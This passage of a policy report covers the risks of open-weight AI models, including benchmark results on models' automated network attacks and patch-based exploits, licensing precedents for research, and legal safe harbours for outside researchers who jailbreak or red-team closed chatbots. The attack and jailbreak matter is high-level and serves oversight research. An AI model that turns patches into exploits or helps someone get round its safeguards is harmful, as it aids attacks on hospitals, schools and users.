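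Open models can also help attackers. Because Firefox's code is public, anyone can see a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 such fixes. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update. This protects them less if a cheap model can work out the flaw from the fix itself.

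These cases suggest that defenders gain most when they get a capability before attackers do. If both sides get the model on the same day, whoever acts faster has the advantage, and that will often be the attacker when the target is a school or a small hospital.

A developer of open models can give defenders a head start too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August, Z.ai judged GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. Two weeks is very little time to repair critical software, though, and the defenders with access to Mythos had about five months.

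### How far open models trail

Without an arrangement of this kind, defenders' head start depends on the gap between open and closed models. Researchers usually measure this gap by finding the date when a closed model first reached an open model's score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) did this for general ability on 3 December 2026. Epoch AI publishes an average based on its own index, and Mozilla estimated the gap from the length of the tasks that models can complete. AISI and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) estimate the gap for hacking.

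| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability | Open models tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best overall | 93 days |
| Raschka | December | General | Amazon Ergo, the best American one | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | May | General | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | Several | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
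| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

The gap shrinks when a strong open model appears and grows until the next one. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later. By Raschka's measure, the gap has not steadily narrowed. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

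The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found nearly twice as large a gap on tests with private questions as on public tests. Part of this difference may arise because the outside companies that host open models for private testing run them badly. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, such as OpenAI's internal research model.

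The largest open models need many processors, so an attacker without a server room is further behind than the table suggests. Epoch AI's list of publications, *Open-weight models*, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

Government testers have concentrated on hacking. AISI had planned to wait for Kimi K3's weights, but it and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due. One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In another, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks.

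| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on the browser test | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Browser flaws that gave the model full control, out of 41 | Not given | 0 | 20 on average |

K3 was therefore much weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The test was easier than a real attack because the simulated network had no active defenders and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the figures compare the models' capabilities and overstate what an ordinary customer could get from the closed ones.

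AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of the next version on three new simulated networks with stronger security. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, about five months before K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI concludes that the gap between open and closed models has broadly held while the hacking ability of openly available models has risen. Defenders therefore have about as much warning as before, but the threats they need to prepare for are getting worse.

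Astral Codex Ten describes closed models' lead of about six months over open models as somewhat reassuring, because well-behaved closed models could help people prepare if open models become dangerous in their own right. It presents human misuse as more worrying, since one person with a downloaded model may be enough to cause harm.

### What one more release adds

The results for Kimi K3 also illustrate marginal risk. Suppose an attacker already has GLM-5.2, which gets to step 11 of the network attack on average. K3 gets to step 17, so the marginal risk of releasing it is the harm those six extra steps make possible.

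An estimate of an open model's marginal risk depends on how well other companies protect their closed models. The closed models get to step 28.5 with their safeguards off, so if attackers could easily defeat those safeguards, K3 would add nothing to what attackers could already do. If the safeguards hold, K3 adds the full six steps.

The average also obscures the fact that K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. A completed attack is far worse for the victim than one that stalls halfway. The best closed models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten. Price also matters. AISI estimated in July that a long attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these models at this task, but an attacker could run it 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

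*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford policy paper, turned this reasoning into a general method. Analysts identify a threat, ask what risk and defences exist without the open model, look for evidence of added risk, and state their uncertainty. The paper applied the method to seven kinds of misuse, from biological weapons to voice cloning, and found that existing studies rarely assessed the added risk rigorously. The review of model families by Paskov and colleagues suggests that developers have done little since then to provide such assessments.

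Without such studies, analysts can describe the risk but not measure it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that open-weight models bring significant benefits for research and business, particularly to people with few resources, but that their misuse is harder to prevent and trace. Even victims often cannot supply the missing data. Hugging Face's staff had the complete log of the attack but could not tell whether the attack used an open or a closed model.

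The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that people worried about extreme risks should not campaign against open releases at one level of capability, but that releases at higher levels would do more harm than good. This fits the evidence that safety researchers get most of their benefit from models well below the level that worries these people.

### Why biology may favour attackers

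Amodei is most doubtful about defence against a pandemic. He worries that a capable model might help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while the defence would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. A vaccine needs trials, factories and clinics, and people have to agree to take it.

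But the attack is harder in biology too. A hacker needs only a computer, and a model can do the whole job, as OpenAI's agents did. Someone making a virus also needs the equipment and practical skill that Kapoor and Narayanan point to, which a model can describe but not supply. If a biological attack did succeed, however, it might be impossible to contain, whereas the damage from a software attack can usually be repaired.

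Amodei is probably right about what would follow a successful release of a virus, but there is little evidence for his assumption that a model could get an attacker that far. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. That result concerns refusals, which users of an open model can remove anyway. AISI's estimates of the gap cover only hacking, and the institute warns against applying them to other abilities.

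Amodei wants testing before release to settle the question. Tests can show how much relevant information a model can provide, and controlled trials could show whether novices who use it do better at real laboratory work than novices with a search engine. Even a good trial would measure only how much the model helps attackers. To compare that with their ability to defend against an attack, governments would also need to know how quickly they could detect an outbreak and produce and deliver a vaccine. They could learn much of this from exercises without an AI model.

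## How other licensing regimes made room for research

Approval rules for AI models are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on research. But scientists who study dangerous pathogens and doctors who test drugs have worked under similar rules for over twenty years, and several studies have measured how their output changed. There is much less data on American encryption controls and the EU's new cybersecurity law, but both apply to software, which people can copy as easily as model weights.

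### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American with ties to a white supremacist group, used a false letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. No law prohibited the purchase, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded in 1996 by ordering a list of dangerous "select agents", which laboratories could send or receive only if they registered. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, Congress extended the rules to anyone who possessed or used a listed agent. Registered laboratories must now accept inspections, and their staff must pass a government security check. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, reports that over 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval by the end of 2012.

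In 2010 Dias and colleagues published a study in the journal *PNAS* of how the stricter rules had affected research. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, left out those that the rules did not affect, such as reviews, and compared the totals with American research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not on the list. Morse gives the averages:

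| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The yearly number of papers on the two listed agents rose markedly, and so did funding. But the cost per paper also rose, by a factor of about 1.5 for Ebola and 3.7 for anthrax, even after allowing for the increase that also affected *Klebsiella*.

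The rules probably explain only part of this. Dias and colleagues did not account for the type of research, and animal experiments in high-security laboratories are expensive under any rules. They also found that many scientists who entered the field after 2002 did not stay. Some might have left because of the paperwork, or they might only have been graduate students moving on. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40 per cent of select-agent researchers said they had paid for security upgrades out of research money. Yet in a later survey, 93 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these agents.

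National totals can rise while individual institutions drop out. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues (2018) interviewed researchers, safety officers and companies. Some institutions had given up select-agent work because of the cost of security and administration, and many had cut back on visiting scientists. Some researchers had moved to subjects that the rules did not cover. Even exemptions took staff time, because laboratories had to document that they qualified. Berger and colleagues interviewed too few people to say how common this was. Dias and colleagues found more institutions in the field after 2002 than before, so departures may have been fairly rare, at least in the early years.

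The government later sorted the agents by danger but did not exempt research. The rules had applied the same controls to every listed agent, and a federal advisory board found that this made legitimate work on the less dangerous ones difficult. In 2009 the board recommended shortening the list or dividing it into tiers. After a 2010 executive order, a federal panel selected 13 agents, including anthrax and Ebola, and laboratories that held them had to add safeguards such as intrusion alarms and ongoing staff checks. Morse describes no easing of the rules for work on the other agents.

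The study suggests that a well-funded field can survive licensing. It provides little evidence about fields without new money, and nobody has promised Ai2 or university AI laboratories a funding increase like the one anthrax researchers got after 2001.

### Drug trials

The EU's Clinical Trials Directive, which member states had to apply from May 2004, is better evidence of how licensing affects small institutions. It required ethical review and official authorisation before a trial could enrol patients, set manufacturing standards for the drugs, and required detailed reporting (Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles, 2006, *The Clinical Trials Directive*). These rules applied to universities and hospitals comparing existing treatments as well as to companies developing new drugs. In *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations*, McMahon, Conway and colleagues (2009) argue that legislators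 wrote the rules with the drug industry in mind and that this inevitably led to fewer non-commercial trials.

Hartmann (2012), in *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive*, compared average yearly applications in the three years before and after each of six countries changed its law. Germany lacks comparable earlier figures for the two kinds of sponsor, but the other five show a wide range:

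| Country | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 592 → 256 (−57%) | 656 → 576 (−12%) |
| France | 310 → 247 (−20%) | 885 → 727 (−18%) |
| Spain | 130 → 104 (−20%) | 446 → 556 (+25%) |
| Netherlands | 292 → 246 (−16%) | 405 → 351 (−13%) |
| Italy | 153 → 260 (+70%) | 433 → 479 (+11%) |

The Directive may not explain all of the British decline, which had begun before it took effect, and Britain was also adding its own layers of local approval. The changes in Spain and the Netherlands could be due to chance. A separate EU-wide study, which Hartmann also reports, found 26 per cent fewer non-commercial applications in 2007 than in 2003, again without statistical significance, while commercial applications rose by 10.5 per cent. None of these comparisons has a control group. Still, the pattern fits what academic researchers said about costs, and the gap between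 British universities and British companies is hard to explain without some effect of regulation.

Italy applied the same Directive and got far more academic trials. It gave non-commercial sponsors a separate legal status, waived their fees for ethics committees and the drug agency, and helped pay for the medicines. It also funded independent research with a 5 per cent levy on drug companies' promotional budgets. Because these measures came together, the effect of the exemptions can't be separated from that of the money. In 2009 a new decree set minimum insurance requirements for trials. Many institutions then limited the number of trials their staff could start, and non-commercial applications fell for the first time in eight years. A similar insurance requirement for model releases could cancel the benefit of a fee waiver for universities just as quickly.

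Some researchers switched to work that needed less approval. *Activation of Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trials with a Pharmaceutical for Cancer Patients*, a German study, reports that the German, Austrian and Swiss society for childhood cancer had 33 trials of improved treatment in 2002 and 2 in 2017. Over the same period, its registries, which record what happens to patients without assigning them to treatments, grew from 1 to 28. Registries are cheaper to run but provide much weaker evidence about which treatment works. AI researchers under strict rules might similarly keep publishing but study older and smaller models.

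The EU replaced the Directive with a regulation that has applied since January 2022. It provides a single application for trials in several countries and lighter rules for "low-intervention" trials, which mostly test approved drugs in their usual use. In October 2026, *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine* still called for European rules that match the risk and burden of academic trials.

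### Published encryption software

In the 1990s American researchers needed an export licence to publish encryption software, a rule that Daniel Bernstein challenged in court. In January 2000 the Commerce Department's export office, then called BXA, relaxed its controls on published source code, partly to take account of open-source development. The exemption at first favoured code that people could use commercially without paying a fee. In 2011 BXA's successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended the exemption to some published programs in machine-readable form. BIS (2011) explained that posting mass-market encryption software for free and anonymous download does not violate the rules, whoever downloads it.

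Under the current BIS rule, published encryption source code is outside export control even if its owner charges companies to use it in products. The developer's only remaining duty is to email the government a link to any code that uses "non-standard" cryptography, such as a method that its inventor has not published and no standards body has adopted. Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* sets this out as a two-part test that a programmer can apply without a lawyer.

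This exemption depends on what someone does with the software, so a company, a professor or a teenager can use it without officials having to decide who counts as a researcher. According to Visual Compliance's *Publicly available mass market encryption software*, officials reasoned that no rule prevented people from making such programs public, and that anyone could download them afterwards. The same reasoning supports not restricting published model weights. It is a poor reason for exempting a dangerous unpublished model, because the government could still prevent the copying.

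### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices. The European Commission's first draft, from September 2022, exempted only open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and it treated charging for technical support as a sign of commerce. A non-profit foundation that funded itself by charging for support could therefore have had a manufacturer's duties for code it gave away. These included assessing risks, documenting the product, showing that it complied with the law and handling vulnerabilities, with large fines for failure.

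Open-source developers objected, and the treatment of their software became one of the most contested parts of the law, according to Greenbone's *Cyber Resilience Act and Open Source Software*. The version that the EU adopted in October 2024 divides responsibility in three:

- Developers who do not make money from their open-source software generally have no duties. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, quotes the passage that treats such software as non-commercial.
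- "Open-source software stewards" are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. They need a cybersecurity policy, must cooperate with regulators and must report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but regulators cannot fine them.
- Companies that sell products containing the software have a manufacturer's full duties.

One organisation can have two of these roles. Greenbone, a German security company, maintains the open-source scanner OPENVAS and also sells products built on it.

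Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. Most other duties, including those of stewards, start on 11 December 2027, so nobody can yet tell whether the compromise protects open-source projects. Commission guidance from 27 July 2026 tries to clarify the boundaries with 67 examples and flowcharts, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*.

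### Forms an exemption can take

These regimes and the AI laws already in force offer several ways to make room for research:

| Basis of the exemption | Example | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | New York's AI law exempts the state's universities | Leaves out non-profit institutes such as Ai2 |
| Purpose | American criminal law allows possession of pathogens for "bona fide research" | The developer's purpose does not bind people who download the model |
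| Scale | California reserves its heavier AI duties for large companies | A small laboratory can build a capable model |
| Non-commercial status | Italy's help for academic drug trials | Whether anyone profits says little about how dangerous a model is |
| Publication | American encryption rules | Would exempt every open model, however capable |
| Lighter duties | Stewards under the Cyber Resilience Act | Someone still has to pay for the duties that remain |

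Italy's experience suggests combining an exemption with funding. Under rules like those for stewards, organisations such as Ai2 could publish a safety policy and report problems they hear about without taking on a large company's duties. The pathogen tiers are based on how dangerous the material is and apply equally to universities and companies. That approach is better for the few models that might be very dangerous, while tests of size or profit are good enough for the rest.

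### Universities under the AI laws in force

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will exempt accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026). It will also exempt Empire AI, a research partnership between government, universities and private donors. California has no comparable exemption, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

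New York's exemption for universities has little effect for now, because no university is known to have trained a model anywhere near the law's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It could matter sooner for fine-tuning, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), like California's law, adds the computation used to modify a model to that of the original training run. If a company published a model above the threshold, a group at Columbia could fine-tune it and post the result without wondering whether it had become a frontier developer. A group at Stanford would still face that question, because California's law has no such exemption.

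The exemption also keeps a university from counting as a "large frontier developer" because of its hospital's revenue. Without it, such a university that crossed the compute threshold would need a published safety framework, regular risk summaries for the state and a disclosure statement, and would have to help pay for the regulator. Ai2 would not be exempt because it is not a university, though its lower revenue would probably leave it with only the lighter duties. The exemption also would not cover the Abu Dhabi university behind K2-Horizon if one of its models crossed the threshold and someone deployed it in New York.

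The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers models made solely for scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university can therefore train and study a model of any size in its laboratory without a provider's duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 did not change either exclusion.

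The AI Act is less clear about models that are published. The guide on Hugging Face says the Act adds no duties when developers mainly want to release a model as a scientific artefact, but the Act requires research to be the *sole* purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists downloads among the ways to place a model on the market. However, the Act also requires the supply to happen "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays, and no court has decided when a university's release meets that condition. Under the Commission's general guide to product law, the relevant factors are the regularity of supply, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. The Cyber Resilience Act's treatment of unmonetised software would favour the university, but it does not bind anyone interpreting the AI Act.

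### When a university publishes a very capable model

Suppose a university in New York trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and posts the weights under the MIT licence. Outside testers then find that the model can break into a well-defended company network. This is plausible because K2-Horizon, trained with less than a tenth of that computation, already nearly matches the leading closed models at using software tools.

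New York's law would not apply because the model was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Above that threshold, the university would still be exempt if publishing the weights counted as academic research. A court might well decide that it did, because researchers publish their results. Even without the exemption, the law would not have stopped the release, since it requires only disclosure.

In Europe, the university would have the full duties for systemic risk if its release was a commercial activity, and possibly none if it was not. A research-only licence could strengthen its case for the research exclusion. But if the model was below the systemic-risk threshold, that licence would disqualify it from the open-source exemption, which requires a licence that allows all uses. Neither kind of licence would make the model less dangerous, because someone planning an attack would ignore the terms.

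A licensing law with New York's exemption would have a bigger gap, because it could stop a company from publishing this model while letting a university publish an identical one. The company could then avoid the regulator by paying a university to release it. The exemption should therefore cover research only up to publication, including training, fine-tuning and sharing the weights with named collaborators. Both existing laws have wording for this. The EU excludes work before a model reaches the market, and New York's definition of deployment excludes giving someone a model mainly for development or evaluation. If the finished model exceeded a capability threshold, the university would need the same test as a company before posting it. A government institute could run that test free of charge and to a deadline, which would help universities in roughly the way Italy's waivers helped hospitals.

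The other regimes did not need to draw the line at publication because the things they regulate can be traced. American laboratories made 3,412 approved transfers of select agents between 2004 and 2010. Morse reports one confirmed loss, and the FBI concluded that a courier's facility had destroyed that shipment. One person with a model's weights can give them to millions of others in an afternoon. Pathogens can also multiply, but growing them takes a laboratory, which inspectors can visit. The closest thing to weights in biology is a DNA sequence, and American controls on sequences are weaker. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the select-agent rules cover synthetic DNA only when it makes up a whole genome.

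Drug regulators can also stop a trial that goes wrong, and the trial can directly hurt only the patients already enrolled. Like model weights, encryption is easy to copy, but it mostly protects its users, so the government could lose control of it without risking a mass-casualty attack. Officials would take a much larger risk by exempting a dangerous AI model on the same terms.

AI research also differs in who needs the exemption. A hospital runs its own trials and a pathogen laboratory keeps its own samples, so exempting them protects their work directly. Most academic AI researchers study models that companies have published. If Meta or Moonshot withheld a model because approval was not worth the wait, an exemption for universities would not give researchers the weights. Exempting weaker models from approval, whoever published them, would protect far more of this research.

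## Safe harbours for researchers who test closed models

Anyone who wants to test a closed model such as ChatGPT needs an account with the company that runs it. If the company objects to the tests, it can close the account or sue the tester. Supporters of independent testing want companies to promise not to ban or sue people who test in good faith.

### What deters outside testers

AI companies' terms of service forbid many of the tests that safety researchers most need to run, including jailbreaking (wording a request so that a model does something its developer trained it to refuse). Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found such bans at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies. They also reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of some public-interest researchers.

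The artist Reid Southen reported that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him repeatedly and kept his subscription fees. It also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to infringe copyright could face legal action. Researchers comparing jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated attempts got their accounts suspended.

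Researchers also worry about two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that people who are allowed to use a computer do not break this law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. That probably protects most people who breach a chatbot's terms, but the Court left open whether a contract can set the limits of access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Researchers feared that a court might treat a chatbot's safeguards as such a lock and a jailbreak as breaking it.

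There is better evidence that companies suspend researchers than that these laws stop research. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024) found many published studies of closed models whose authors reported no trouble, and no specific project that section 1201 had prevented. Such a review can easily miss projects that nobody dared to start. Longpre and colleagues admit that their own evidence has the same gap, because it comes from people who went ahead with their research. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre adds that less established researchers also worry about their chances of being hired by the companies they test.

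### Two promises

Longpre and colleagues ask companies to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take or threaten legal action against good-faith researchers who followed its policy on disclosing flaws. It would treat their research as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

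Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the researcher's account. It could not restrict research for conflicting with its interests. It would offer a research access programme with independent review of proposals, hear appeals against suspensions, and restore accounts it had wrongly restricted.

Both promises would cover research into any behaviour of the model, including behaviour that the usage policy forbids. Most existing safe harbours cover only traditional security flaws, such as a way into another customer's account. In return, researchers would have to follow rules adapted from computer security:

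- Test only the systems that the company has declared open to testing.
- Report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal.
- Avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming other users.
- Never deliberately seek other people's data. If a flaw exposes some, stop testing, report it immediately and delete all copies.

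The most important condition concerns who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves, so either company could withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues want a standard that the researcher could defend in court. Legal protection would depend on conduct, so an artist or a journalist could qualify as easily as a professor.

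Account suspensions are harder to handle because a company has to act quickly, often without knowing who is using an account. The proposal suggests letting trusted universities and non-profits choose the researchers. Each institution would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role in research on Meta's social media data.

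Alternatively, researchers could register their plans in advance. When the company's systems flagged an account, staff would check whether its owner belonged to a recognised institution, whether the violations matched the registered plan, and whether the researcher had kept to the disclosure policy. The company could still suspend the account, but it would have to give the researcher's institution its reasons. The researcher could then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in about 30 days. Someone working alone, like Southen, might struggle to qualify.

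An open letter published alongside the proposal in March 2024 attracted more than 350 signatories. ARVA, a non-profit that studies AI flaws, helped to write the letter. ARVA's demands include fairer access to models and basic protection for researchers.

### Company policies since 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024:

| Company | Legal protection for outside testers | Reasons given for penalties | Appeals |
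|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security research, at the company's sole discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | Stress tests allowed, but no explicit legal promise | No | No |
| Google | None listed | Some | No |
| Inflection | None | Some | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

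OpenAI added its clause on academic safety research after reading a draft of the paper. A year later, in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found that still no major developer offered researchers comprehensive protection. They credited Google with legally protecting security research, and Anthropic with a new programme that paid people for finding jailbreaks in high-risk fields such as biological weapons and hacking.

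In January 2026, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that Anthropic's disclosure policy still defined good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. In the policy, Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish but asked them to agree the timing with the company. OpenAI selected and commissioned a network of outside testers, and ran a separate programme for research on safety and misuse.

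A survey in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that by June, researchers could report security flaws to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI also had a form for safety incidents, while Google directed complaints about harmful content to separate channels. These companies now have more reporting channels than they did in 2024, but a reporting form does not in itself protect the person who fills it in. Someone who finds a security flaw is still much better protected than someone who studies whether a chatbot gives worse advice to Black users.

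Companies have also given a few outsiders deeper access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave one researcher from Redwood Research the same access as an employee. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators permanent access of that kind in September 2026. Researchers the companies have not chosen still depend on ordinary accounts, and they need a safe harbour most.

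### A chatbot that leaks an address

Suppose a doctoral student asks a chatbot to draft a letter, and it prints a stranger's name, phone number and home address. She reports this to the company on 1 March. Chatbots often invent plausible details, so she tests whether this one leaks what users type by entering the details of fictional people in one account and trying to extract them from another. On 3 March the company's automated system detects hundreds of odd requests and suspends both accounts. She wants to publish what she found.

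| Protection | Her accounts | Her legal position | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Closed, perhaps without explanation | The company can sue or threaten to | Possible, at her own risk |
| Legal safe harbour only | May stay closed | The company has promised not to sue | From 30 May, but she can't check whether the company has fixed the leak |
| Technical safe harbour only | Restored if her appeal succeeds | The company can still sue | Her university's lawyers may advise against it |
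| Both | Restored if her appeal succeeds | The company has promised not to sue | From 30 May, with a test of the repair |

The publication date is based on the usual 90 days of confidentiality after her report. If she appeals on the day of the suspension and the reviewer takes 30 days, she should have a decision by 2 April. She would then have eight weeks to test the company's fix before publishing. If she had only the legal safe harbour, she might also lose the accounts she needs for the rest of her doctorate. That could be a stronger reason to keep quiet than the remote chance of a lawsuit.

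If a researcher finds a flaw by accident and has not registered her project in advance, the company could suspend her even under the technical safe harbour. Advance registration works well for planned studies but poorly for accidental discoveries. A company could fix this by letting people register when they first report a flaw.

The case also shows a problem with the researcher's duties. Read strictly, they required her to stop testing as soon as the stranger's address appeared, so she might lose both protections even for her tests with invented people. She would clearly have lost them if she had tried to extract more real addresses. That prohibition makes sense, but a company could easily dismiss a single leaked address as a coincidence. The company should therefore explain in its policy how researchers can continue testing with invented data.

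Both promises would bind only the company. The stranger could still sue her if she published the address, and prosecutors could still charge her if she had broken a criminal law.

### The Copyright Office's refusal

Every three years, the US government decides which activities to exempt from section 1201. Security researchers already had an exemption when Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would cover research on bias in generative AI. Academic researchers, the security company HackerOne and others supported the petition and asked that the exemption also cover other harmful outputs. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of such research.

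The Office agreed that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but in October 2024 it recommended refusing the exemption. It concluded that section 1201 probably did not prohibit what the researchers were doing:

1. **New accounts.** A researcher who opens another account after a ban still logs in with a valid password. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission.
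2. **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. They do not lock up a copyrighted work, and researchers who space out their requests are complying with the limit.
3. **Jailbreaks.** A chatbot accepts an almost endless variety of prompts, and on the evidence submitted it processes a jailbreak like any other prompt. The Office therefore doubted that a jailbreak breaks a lock at all.

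The Office thought the researchers' real problem was that companies control their own platforms. An exemption from copyright law would not oblige Midjourney to reopen an account. The Office quoted Longpre and colleagues' own observation that legal safe harbours do not prevent suspensions. It also feared that an exemption would imply that similar research was illegal without an exemption.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these decisions, supported an exemption. It agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits, but thought a jailbreak could break the law if it made a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company gives it. It also gave more weight than the Office did to researchers' stated fears, which the Office replied were too vague. The Office also had doubts about an exemption for research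 on other people's servers, because someone could abuse it and it might impose substantial computing costs on the companies.

The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted the recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). The researchers lost the petition but gained an official opinion that section 1201 probably does not apply to ordinary jailbreaking. The opinion doesn't bind the courts, but it would help a researcher defend against a company's lawsuit. On the three-year schedule, the next set of exemptions is due in late 2027. To win an exemption then, petitioners would need to name projects that researchers abandoned because of section 1201, not because they feared losing their accounts.

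### Prosecutors and legislators

In 2022 the Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The department defines this as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety.

The student's research would probably qualify, because a chatbot that reveals one user's data to another has a security flaw. A study of whether a chatbot encourages self-harm fits the definition much less well, because the results would improve safety but there may be no security flaw to correct. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, but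 the department still hadn't issued that guidance when the company launched its own framework in January 2026. The policy also restrains only federal prosecutors, so companies can still sue.

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. The bills now before Congress focus on evaluators with an official role, and rights for those evaluators would not protect a student with an ordinary account. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but not outside testers.

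Klyman, Longpre and colleagues want governments to require safe harbours if companies do not adopt them voluntarily, and cite the EU's rules protecting independent research on social media. Legislators could add a safe-harbour clause to any of the current bills without settling the argument over licensing, because it would not require anyone to approve a model. Companies can also act without a law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that they publish permission to test, name a place to send reports, and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws.

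Testing whether an image model will produce sexual images of children can be a crime, and so can keeping the results as evidence. Companies cannot waive criminal law, so only governments can remove this legal risk. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to give clear guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for responsible testing of this kind.

### HackerOne's framework

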